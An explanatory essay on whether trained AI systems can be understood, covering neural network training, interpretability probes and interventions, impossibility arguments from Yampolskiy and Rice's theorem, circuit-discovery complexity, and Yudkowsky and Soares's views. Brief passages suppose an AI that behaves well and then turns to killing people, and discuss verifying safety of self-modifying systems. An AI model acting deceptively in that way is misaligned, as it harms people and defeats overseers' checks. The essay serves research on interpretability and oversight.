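# Whether AI minds will be unknowable to humans, and what interpretability research has found

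## What people design in an AI system and what training produces

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers build these systems by writing a program that adjusts numbers, running it on a very large set of examples, and keeping the final numbers. The resulting system may translate, write software or solve mathematics olympiad problems, but no engineer wrote down how it does so, which is why the field exists. Researchers disagree about how much humans do or can know about AI minds, where "mind" can mean just the processing that leads from what a system receives to what it does. Some expect that humans will never be able to understand the insides of advanced systems. Others think that people could understand them but do not yet, or that people already know a good deal from how engineers train the systems or from looking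 inside them.

### A network small enough to write out

Modern AI systems are neural networks. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a widely used textbook, describes such a network as a collection of small computing units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. This function is often max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The output is the neuron's activation. Activations change with every input, while the weights, which usually include the biases, stay the same once training is over.

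The same textbook works through a network, adapted from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, that has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. Between the inputs and the output is a hidden layer of two neurons, whose activations are h1 = max(0, x + y) and h2 = max(0, x + y − 1). The output is h1 − 2·h2. The network has four weights of 1 leading into the hidden layer, biases of 0 and −1, and weights of 1 and −2 leading out. All of these numbers are visible, but none is labeled with its purpose, so the way to find the purpose is to calculate the output for each of the four possible input pairs.

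| x | y | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise, a function logicians call exclusive or. The hidden neurons also have meanings. The first, h1, counts how many inputs are 1, and h2 is 1 only when both are. The output is the count, minus 2 when both inputs are 1. This description holds only for the inputs the designer had in mind. For example, it doesn't apply when x = 3 and y = 0, where the network returns −1.

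The hidden layer is essential here because no single unit can compute exclusive or, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969. Someone who already knew the target could set a larger network's weights by hand, as one online textbook does. But *Breaking Through*, a chapter of that textbook, points out that in 1969 nobody had a broadly effective method for finding such weights automatically.

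### From one correction to a language model

Engineers now use a method called gradient descent. Suppose the tiny network has all the right weights except w, the weight from h2 to the output, which starts at −1 instead of −2. On the input x = 1, y = 1 the output is 2 + w, which is 1, and the right answer is 0. The training program measures the mistake with a loss function, here the square of the error, (2 + w)², which is also 1. It then works out how the loss would change if w changed slightly. The derivative is 2(2 + w), or 2, so a small increase in w would increase the loss. The program therefore lowers w by the derivative times the learning rate, a small number that a person picked in advance. With a learning rate of 0.1, w goes from −1 to −1.2, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64. The next step takes w to −1.36 and the loss to about 0.41. Further steps bring w closer to −2.

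Nobody wrote into the program that −2 means "cancel the count when both inputs are on". The program only applied the rule θ ← θ − η·∂L/∂θ to each weight θ, where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. In real training, all the weights change at once, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the derivatives efficiently.

A language model is a much larger network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) compare pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, to a game devised by Claude Shannon in which a player guesses a text one piece at a time and hears the right answer after each miss. In their example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44. If "all" comes next in the text, the usual loss is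 −ln 0.44, about 0.82. Adjusting the weights to raise the probability to 0.5 would lower the loss to 0.69.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and biases, and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. Some of those tokens are hard to predict without knowledge. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires a little arithmetic, and completing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* requires knowing that it was Virginia Woolf. Correcting the model's predictions pushes the weights towards values that encode such knowledge, but no one enters the facts or decides where in the network they should go.

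After pretraining, further stages shape how the model responds. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on a collection of requests and good replies. Preference alignment uses pairs of replies in which a person or another model has chosen one over the other, and makes replies like the chosen one more probable. Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems with a checkable answer. The model writes a whole attempt, a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the tokens of high-scoring attempts become more likely. One problem in the textbook asks how many slices there are in two large pizzas of 16 and two small ones of 8. The program can reward the answer 48 without containing any method for reaching it, so the method the model uses depends on the weights that training produces.

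Engineers create the training setup. They write the architecture (the layers, connections and fixed functions), collect and filter the data, state the objective that the loss measures, and choose the learning rule. They do not write the values of the weights, what any neuron responds to, or the procedure by which the finished model answers a question. Training picks one function from a general family, and *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, notes the advantage that the designer has to find only the right family, not the right function.

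### What researchers look for inside

A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that the network uses. In the tiny network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the hidden pattern h1 = 1, h2 = 0, so the hidden layer records how many inputs were on but not which one. A feature is one property or concept that a network represents, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighting of many neurons. In this network, "exactly one of the two" is a direction with a weight of 1 on h1 and −2 on h2.

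Researchers have to discover the features in large networks. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a well-known case from 2017 in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "world model"?* Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Although the training objective did not include sentiment, they found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, as accurately as the best purpose-built predictors of the day.

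The main tool for such discoveries is the probe, a simple model that a researcher trains to read a given property from the activations. One weakness is that the property may have been just as easy to read from the raw input. Li and colleagues therefore count a representation as learned only if no equally simple function of the input gives the property. The tiny network passes this test because no linear formula in x and y gives "exactly one of the two", but h1 − 2·h2 does.

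Even a good probe shows only that information is present. Later work questioned how much the sentiment neuron contributed to the network's predictions, with unclear results. To settle such doubts, researchers use interventions, in which they deliberately change activations or weights and observe the effect on the output. In activation patching, a common form of intervention, they copy an activation from one run into another. For example, h2 is 0 in the run on (1, 0), and copying that value into the run on (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 2. This is direct evidence that the network uses h2 to cancel the count, which a correlation between h2 and "both inputs are on" could not provide.

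### Four things one could know about a mind

A person might know what a system will do. Anyone who memorises the table above can predict the tiny network's outputs without looking inside it. A person might also know what the system computes and why. This network computes exclusive or because someone chose its weights for that task. A person might also know how the network does this, which is by counting the active inputs and then cancelling the count if both are active. Finally, a person might know what the network's parts represent. Here, h1 represents the count and h2 represents whether both inputs are active.

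We can know what task a network performs without knowing how it performs it. A different network, with h1 = max(0, x − y), h2 = max(0, y − x) and output h1 + h2, gives the same four answers, but no part of it counts how many inputs are 1. One neuron responds when only x is 1, and the other when only y is 1. Li and colleagues make the same point with noughts and crosses. A lookup table could predict every next position of the board from the list of moves, but it would be odd to say that the table contained a model of the game.

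The neuroscientist David Marr gave cognitive science a standard way to separate such questions, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his three levels to AI. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers how a physical system, or a set of weights and neurons, realises them. "What it computes and why" belongs to the computational level. "How it computes" and "what its parts represent" both belong to the algorithmic level, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) accordingly divides research at that level into interpreting algorithms and interpreting representations.

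Knowledge at any level can help predict behaviour, though prediction is not a level of its own. Ku and colleagues describe work by Thomas McCoy and others, who reasoned from the training objective alone that a model trained to predict text should do worse when the right answer is a rare string. GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. Researchers could expect this kind of gap without examining the network, but the result does not explain how GPT-4 counts.

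The levels can describe two different objects, which causes some confusion. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), by Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed, applies them to the learning process, where "the algorithm" is the training procedure people wrote. If the levels are applied to the trained network instead, "the algorithm" is whatever the weights carry out. An engineer can know every line of the training procedure and not know what procedure it produced. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the resulting puzzle in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Engineers understand the hardware, can write out the matrix multiplications and specified the objective themselves, yet researchers fail to predict many of a model's abilities from its objective, data and architecture.

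Researchers can pursue all four kinds of knowledge without answering whether there is anything it is like to be an AI system. That question has its own literature, which includes *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026).

### Two senses of "opaque"

People often call neural networks black boxes. Thomas Fel, who studied vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, prefers "glass box" in Harvard's *A beautiful puzzle*, an interview about his work: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." The word "yet" limits his claim to the present. A system is opaque in practice if people do not understand it with the tools and time they have, and opaque in principle if no human could understand it with any tools. Secrecy is a different obstacle from either kind of opacity. Companies withhold the weights of many leading models, which keeps outsiders from examining them, but publishing the weights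 would remove that obstacle immediately.

A failed attempt to read a network doesn't show which of the two senses applies, because we would expect failure under either. A successful reading shows that the network was not opaque in principle, at least in the aspect that was read, but not whether people could read a far more capable one. It also matters which of the four kinds of knowledge a claim denies. A system could be predictable even if some of its parts are unreadable, and people might be able to read each part of a system that nobody can predict as a whole.

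Researchers have taken four positions that draw on these distinctions. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that advanced AI is opaque in principle, because a system much more intelligent than people will act for reasons no person could fully understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold that people could understand AI minds but don't yet, because engineers have "grown, not crafted" them. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, who work between neuroscience and machine learning, argue that a network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule give people a compact understanding of it that a list of its weights cannot. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, holds that researchers can read trained networks directly, even if a network represents more features than it has neurons (the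 hypothesis of superposition) and they need a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

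## The case that advanced AI minds are unknowable in principle

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two overlapping claims about advanced AI. Unexplainability, which concerns what an AI could tell us, is the claim that for some decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility, which concerns what we could understand, is the claim that for some decisions no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. Yampolskiy applies these claims mainly to a superintelligent system, one smarter than any person, that acts in new and unrestricted settings. He accepts that people can fully explain a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he expects a range of systems in between.

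One of his examples is a neural network that decides on loans from a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred facts and all the weights would be useless to the applicant. Naming the two most important facts would be more helpful but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

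1. A decision by an advanced AI depends on a huge number of factors, perhaps billions.
2. A completely accurate explanation keeps all the information that was relevant to the decision.
3. For some decisions, nothing much shorter than the complete model keeps all of that information.
4. People cannot understand an explanation as large as the complete model.
5. Therefore, some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

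The size of current models supports premises 1 and 4, since nobody could make sense of a list of 405 billion numbers. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Yampolskiy supports with a fact about compression. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information, and any lossless method can shorten fewer than 1 in 500 of them by ten bits or more. If we encode each decision and the model that made it as a string, some of these strings might have no shorter equivalent.

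But the fact that most strings are incompressible shows only that a randomly chosen string probably is, and training doesn't choose weights at random. A function that reports whether an odd number of 100 switches are on can be described exactly in one sentence, even though a table of its outputs would have about 10^30 rows. Researchers have found a similarly short, exact explanation for a small network that does modular addition. Whether a far more capable system's decisions have enough structure for such an explanation is an empirical question that can't be settled by counting strings. Yampolskiy adds that an AI could limit itself to explainable decisions only by giving up better ones, but this assumes that the best decisions are often incompressible.

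Premise 2 is also stricter than it looks. If two facts about an applicant are enough for a refusal, whatever the other 98 are, then naming those two gives an exact reason for the refusal, though not a full account of the network's arithmetic. If the other 98 could have changed the result, Yampolskiy is right that the short explanation is inaccurate. In a 2021 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, he accepts that a small loss of information may not matter between two agents of nearly equal intelligence. He expects the loss to grow as the gap in intelligence widens. This makes explainability a matter of degree, and we can't infer from the conclusion about complete accuracy how much a good partial explanation would leave out.

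Yampolskiy has two other arguments for the same conclusion. One is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can't fully understand a mind with many more. But understanding a system doesn't require a separate mental state for each of its states. A child could learn how a mileage counter works even if it had enough digits to have more possible states than any brain.

The other argument treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so some decisions would have no explanation. However, the statement that a given network produces a given output on a given input can always be proved by writing out the network's arithmetic. Yampolskiy himself says that his translation of decisions into conjectures need not preserve their meaning. In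 a later survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list both unexplainability and incomprehensibility as not proven. They point out that the 2019 arguments assume an explanation is a proof and never define what accuracy is measured against. They do list a related theorem as proven, but its author, Charlesworth, defines comprehending a program as being able to produce correct proofs about it.

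### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, is a more general result about computation. If some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, such as ever producing a particular output, then no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose someone had a procedure that could tell whether any given program is harmful. To find out whether a program P stops, they could write a new program that runs P in isolation and does something harmful if P stops. The new program is harmful exactly when P stops, so the procedure would also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

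In the 2021 interview, Yampolskiy imagines that aliens send us the code of a superintelligence. He argues that we couldn't tell whether it was friendly, because after ten minutes of good behaviour it might decide to kill us in the eleventh. But the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, and people can still prove things about a particular one. The tiny network from the previous section takes any two numbers, so it has infinitely many inputs. Let s = x + y. If s is 0 or less, the output is 0. If s is between 0 and 1, the output is s. If s is greater than 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1), or 2 − s. So we know, without testing every input, that the output never exceeds 1.

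Other researchers draw more limited conclusions from the theorem. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use it to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard for its outputs. They recommend that engineers build systems from operations already proved to meet the standard. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether people could decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent, moral or contained.

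Yampolskiy replies in the interview that developers are, in many ways, getting arbitrary code, because perhaps only a tenth of projects to build general AI have a safety team. However, a careless company's network is still one particular network, and where it came from doesn't determine whether anyone can prove something about it. Rice's theorem also covers only a program's behavior and doesn't address how the program works or what its parts represent.

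A language model in use is also finite. Its weights are fixed, its numbers have limited precision, and it accepts a limited number of tokens. Someone could in principle check how it responds to every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 possible inputs, or about 10^4,699. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody will ever complete such a check, but the obstacle is the amount of computation it would take.

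Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied where this boundary lies for transformer encoders, a type of network that can classify text. They asked whether there is a procedure that can determine if any input makes a given encoder output "yes". Many safety checks come down to this problem, such as checking whether an encoder accepts any forbidden input. For idealised encoders with no limit on input length, they proved that no procedure always gives the right answer, even if the precision of the numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. A procedure does exist if the input has a maximum length, or if the network uses fixed-width arithmetic as real computers do, but in the worst case it requires an extremely large amount of computation.

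Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts this distinction in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He grants that a procedure could check a single fixed, finite system, although the worst cases would take too long. But he argues that no procedure can tell in every case whether a system that rewrites itself will keep a safety property after its next change. Asking a second general AI to do the checking doesn't help, because someone would have to check that AI too. This is again a result about a whole class of systems, so engineers could permit only changes that come with a proof of safety. He replies that any such restriction sacrifices some generality, speed of checking or exactness. That may be a serious problem for keeping a changing AI safe, but it gives no reason to think that people can't understand the AI as it is now.

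### Predicting a system and understanding it

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, also uses two arguments about prediction. One comes from Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that people cannot predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. Wolfram studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The rule may fit on one line. Someone who knows the rule knows how the automaton works, even if the only way to find the millionth step is to compute every step before it.

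Irreducibility therefore limits prediction more than it limits understanding, and people can still run a copy of the system and watch it. Useful shortcuts may also be possible. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who predicted the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems by leaving out small details.

The other argument is Vinge's principle, that a less intelligent agent can't accurately predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. It is named after the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Yampolskiy offers a short proof. A person who could predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and would therefore be equally smart. But by definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.

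At most, this argument rules out complete and exact prediction by a person without help. Someone who isn't a grandmaster can find out a chess program's next move by running a copy of it. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and he distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability and incomprehensibility.

People could understand the chess computer Deep Blue's methods without being able to predict its moves. Yampolskiy points out that its developers knew it would try to win but didn't know which moves it would make. However, they had written its code by hand, and anyone who reads the code can work out what each part does.

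Explanations can also be easier to follow than to discover. Yampolskiy imagines a superintelligent chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. A player who would never have found the sacrifice could check the reasoning if the opponent had few enough possible replies at each move. Otherwise the proof would be too long for a person to check, which Yampolskiy thinks is one reason we could fail to understand explanations of AI decisions.

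### Concepts that people might be unable to form

The chess player in this example already has all the necessary concepts. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that some kinds of mind may be unable to form certain concepts, a limit he called cognitive closure. He thought humans couldn't form the concepts needed to understand how the brain produces consciousness. If an AI's reasoning relied on concepts humans can't form, extra time and better explanations wouldn't help us understand it. Of the arguments here, this one would most clearly show that AI is unknowable in principle, if it applied.

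Conitzer illustrates such a gap in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, which imagines humans who serve ants and get satisfaction from killing anteaters. In one scenario, the humans breed anteaters on farms and release them beside ant colonies to have more to kill. Even afterward, the ants cannot understand what happened because they cannot grasp the concept of an anteater farm. In another, the humans identify a fungus that is destroying the colonies but can't explain infectious disease to the ants.

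Conitzer acknowledges that he can't give a direct example of an option that no human could have dreamed of, so he relies on an analogy with ants. The analogy assumes that AI will be as far above us as we are above ants, and he suggests that many people who work on controlling AI have something less extreme in mind. Unlike ants, people can use language and mathematics to build new concepts from old ones, and infectious disease was itself once a new concept. This doesn't prove that humans can learn every concept, but it makes the analogy weak evidence that they can't. Researchers can test particular cases by trying to teach people concepts that a machine uses.

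Yampolskiy argues from intelligence more generally. He notes that universities select students by test scores because some subjects demand a certain level of ability, and he predicts a barrier for any concept that would require an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. But the highest score on record doesn't measure the hardest thing a person could learn, especially with years of study and help from others. He also notes that human short-term memory holds about seven items, while a machine could work with a trillion. People routinely get around this limit by writing things down. In the interview, he agrees that notes, computers and narrow AI systems would help, but he doubts they would close the gap.

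He compares people to simple automata that cannot recognise languages that more powerful machines can. He then concedes that, with infinite time, people would in theory belong to the same class as the superintelligent machine. The comparison therefore supports the view that the machine would be opaque to people in practice, perhaps in a way that is very hard to overcome, but not in principle.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

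Even if people can understand every concept an AI uses, they still have to find those concepts and the computations that use them. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for circuits, connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the amount of computation needed for such searches grows with the size of the network. They worked with multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network that includes the tiny exclusive-or example and forms part of most language models.

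A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. In the tiny network, the hidden neuron h1 is sufficient for the input (0, 1), because without h2 the output is still 1. It isn't sufficient for (1, 1), where the network needs h2 to cancel the count. A researcher who tested only the first three rows of the table would wrongly conclude that h2 does nothing. Adolfi and colleagues therefore distinguish local searches, which cover known inputs, from global ones, which cover all possible inputs.

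A network with 100 hidden neurons has about 10^30 possible subsets of those neurons, far too many to check one by one. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for some searches of this kind, no fast method works for every network, on the standard assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. "Fast" here means in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

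| What a researcher wants to find, for known inputs | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| A small set of neurons whose activations, copied from another run, reproduce that run's output | NP-complete |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Polynomial time |
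| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time |

Finding a small sufficient circuit for all possible inputs is harder still. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, or if an approximately minimal circuit is acceptable under any of the standard definitions of approximation.

Finding a circuit takes less computation if it doesn't have to exclude every unneeded neuron. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that remained just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. This takes at most one run of the model per neuron, but the circuit may still include many neurons that contribute nothing.

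These are worst-case results, so a problem counts as hard if it is hard for some networks, even if it is easier for the networks that training produces. The NP-complete searches also translate into a well-studied logic problem that existing programs often handle well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues agree that trained networks might have structure that makes these problems easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing search methods often disagree and often find circuits that fail to reproduce the network's behaviour. They add that the hardness results shouldn't "paralyze efforts" to interpret networks.

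Faster methods exist for less demanding tasks. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, CircuitLasso, which requires computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the network that a researcher examines. This is compatible with the hardness results, because inferring a plausible circuit is a different task from guaranteeing the smallest one that works. The hardness results apply to any investigator, including a superintelligent one, so they aren't evidence of a special weakness in human minds, but they are good evidence that complete answers about large networks may remain out of reach in practice.

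### A reply from two pessimists

In *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that intelligence is beyond human understanding. Their main warning, that a superintelligent AI nobody controls would kill everyone, doesn't depend on this question, since an AI could be dangerous whether or not anyone could ever understand it. The question matters to them because a mature science of intelligence might one day let people build superintelligent AI safely.

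Many scientists once believed that chemistry and physics could never explain life, and as late as 1903 Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to a "vital principle". This history is a good reason not to treat present ignorance as permanent. But Gödel and Turing proved that some things are impossible, so we still have to examine each claim of impossibility separately.

They next argue that intelligence has regularities. Bees have specialised abilities and can build hives but not dams, whereas humans designed nuclear reactors with roughly the same brain that made stone handaxes. If every task needed its own machinery, there might be no general principles to discover. Human behaviour is also regular at a smaller scale. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke word for word on different occasions, which suggests that a stable process in the brain produces it. A mother can often predict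 her child's behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can, so some of the structure must be knowable without simulating every neuron.

Finally, they point to progress researchers have already made. Probability theory and information theory explain precisely what makes one hypothesis simpler than another and how strongly evidence supports each. Deep Blue shows that people can fully understand a system that outperforms them, at least in one narrow field. It is weaker evidence about systems with general abilities, because nobody has yet written one by hand.

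Yudkowsky and Soares are much less confident about large language models. They say it isn't clear that a complete and short description of how ChatGPT works could exist, because the machinery behind a single behaviour might be spread over a thousand places in the network. So premise 3 of Yampolskiy's argument could be true of some decisions by such a model. They compare this to a burning log. We may never be able to predict which fragment of wood will be the first ember to float away, but we know what fire is, why it happens and how to control it. Similarly, they think people could come to understand intelligence even if they can never work out some details of a particular AI. They also don't think an intelligent system has to be as messy inside as ChatGPT.

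## The case that AI minds are knowable but not yet known

Yudkowsky and Soares titled a chapter of their book "Grown, Not Crafted", a phrase that distinguishes what AI engineers know from what they don't. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another of the book's online supplements, explains that the readable code engineers write is only the machinery for growing an AI. Engineers learn by experiment which changes to the machinery produce more capable systems, and they can do this well for months without looking at any weights. An engineer who hears that nobody understands AI may be indignant because they take it as a claim about the training process.

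In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's opaque reasoning, and later made the same claim to the UK Parliament. Yudkowsky and Soares report in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. They add that a partner at the firm later acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true.

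The people who run a network have every weight and can record every activation. They can also give the same input to a thousand identical copies and change a different number in each, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this access should make it possible to reverse engineer an AI. On this view, people don't understand AI minds because gradient descent lets them build a system without understanding it, and few have tried to understand it afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable.

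But complete access doesn't guarantee that a manageable explanation exists. The case also depends on trained networks having structure that people can describe. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption as the "Explanatory View Hypothesis", which holds that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand.

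### The comparison with Deep Blue

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's understanding of AI with what engineers knew about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its engineers could have fully explained what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed one. Interpretability researchers more often find a concept that a number is related to, much as biochemists might suspect that a protein has something to do with Parkinson's disease. Yudkowsky and Soares say that all interpretability work so far has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had, though they admit they didn't calculate this figure.

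In 2024 many language models answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each part of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they gave Llama the question, the summaries linked some of the strongest activations to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. The researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, and the model gave the right answer.

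Because the researchers intervened, the result is evidence that those activations helped cause the mistake. It doesn't explain how the model compares decimals when it gets the answer right. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but he and Soares point out that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

Overall, they guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be to tackle the big problems in AI. To measure this, someone would have to specify those problems, choose a unit of understanding, and work out how much understanding the problems require and how much researchers already have.

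One candidate for the unit is the share of a model's performance that an explanation accounts for. Suppose a model's average loss rises from 2 to 3 when researchers disable one part, but only to 2.2 when they replace that part with the calculation their explanation describes. The explanation then accounts for 0.8 of the 1-point increase, or 80%. One participant in the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* is sceptical of the field partly because its explanations leave much of the performance unaccounted for. Even a high score could be misleading, because an explanation that works on ordinary text may fail in the rare situations where a model is dangerous.

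Two proposals instead assess people's understanding. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) has decision-makers grade their grasp of each part of a safety argument as "not at all", "its role only", "partially" or "fully", and record whether the decision depends on that part. In one worked example, the decision depended on how well some oversight controls were claimed to perform, but the assessor understood only the role of that claim in the argument. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) would have independent auditors question developers, who would have to show without AI assistance that they understand their own contributions. If they couldn't, the auditors could delay the affected research, subject to appeal. Both methods could reveal that a team understands less than it thinks, though neither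 would measure how far interpretability has to go.

### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares call interpretability researchers "the biochemists of AI", since both groups take apart something that an inhuman optimiser built without documentation. In biology the optimiser is natural selection. A biologist may know exactly how mutation and inheritance work, and that selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, without knowing how a brain recognises a face. In the same way, a researcher may know the update rule of gradient descent without knowing how a model does arithmetic.

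Evolution and gradient descent are also mathematically similar. Buckman notes in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under certain assumptions, evolution approaches gradient descent in the limit, because the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. Backpropagation calculates that gradient directly, which is far more efficient than waiting for some organisms to out-reproduce others.

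But evolution and training act on different things. Evolution shaped the brain's architecture, starting state and way of learning, whereas AI engineers choose these themselves, as *Natural selection vs gradient descent* points out. The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects, in a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that evolution affected minds only indirectly, through a genome that sets up a learning process, while engineers train the whole system directly. Buckman, who favours the analogy, concedes that language models have more parameters than human DNA could hold. The genome's roughly 3 billion base pairs would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. In this respect, training looks more like the learning a person does in a lifetime.

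Engineers also have experimental control that biologists lack, because they choose the training data. Biologists can't rerun human evolution without the ice ages to see what would change. But if engineers suspect that certain documents caused an unwanted behavior, they can remove the documents, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Retraining the largest models is very expensive, so researchers mostly do this with small ones. The comparison can also show where a behavior came from without showing how the network produces it.

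So the analogy is good evidence that knowing how a mind was formed isn't the same as knowing how it works, but weak evidence that a network must be as hard to study as a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that neuroscientists know more about brains than AI researchers know about AIs, even though neuroscientists can't record every neuron. They offer no measurement of this, and they grant that neuroscience is much older and has had far more money. If they are right, access to a network's internals has not been enough to understand it so far.

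### Whether to study the parts or the whole

More money might not help if researchers are studying models at the wrong level of detail. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that modern AI models are complex systems, with many weak, nonlinear connections among huge numbers of components. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists, for instance, don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere.

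Their article, published by AI Frontiers, also makes an argument about size, much like Yampolskiy's. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If an explanation that short captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved "ages ago". A summary could cover the typical cases but would leave out the unusual ones, which carry many of the risks.

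Hendrycks and Hiscott then review interpretability's track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values, so the maps couldn't have been showing what it had learned. In the language model BERT, researchers found a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to other kinds when they used a different dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involved in one task, and those parts explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

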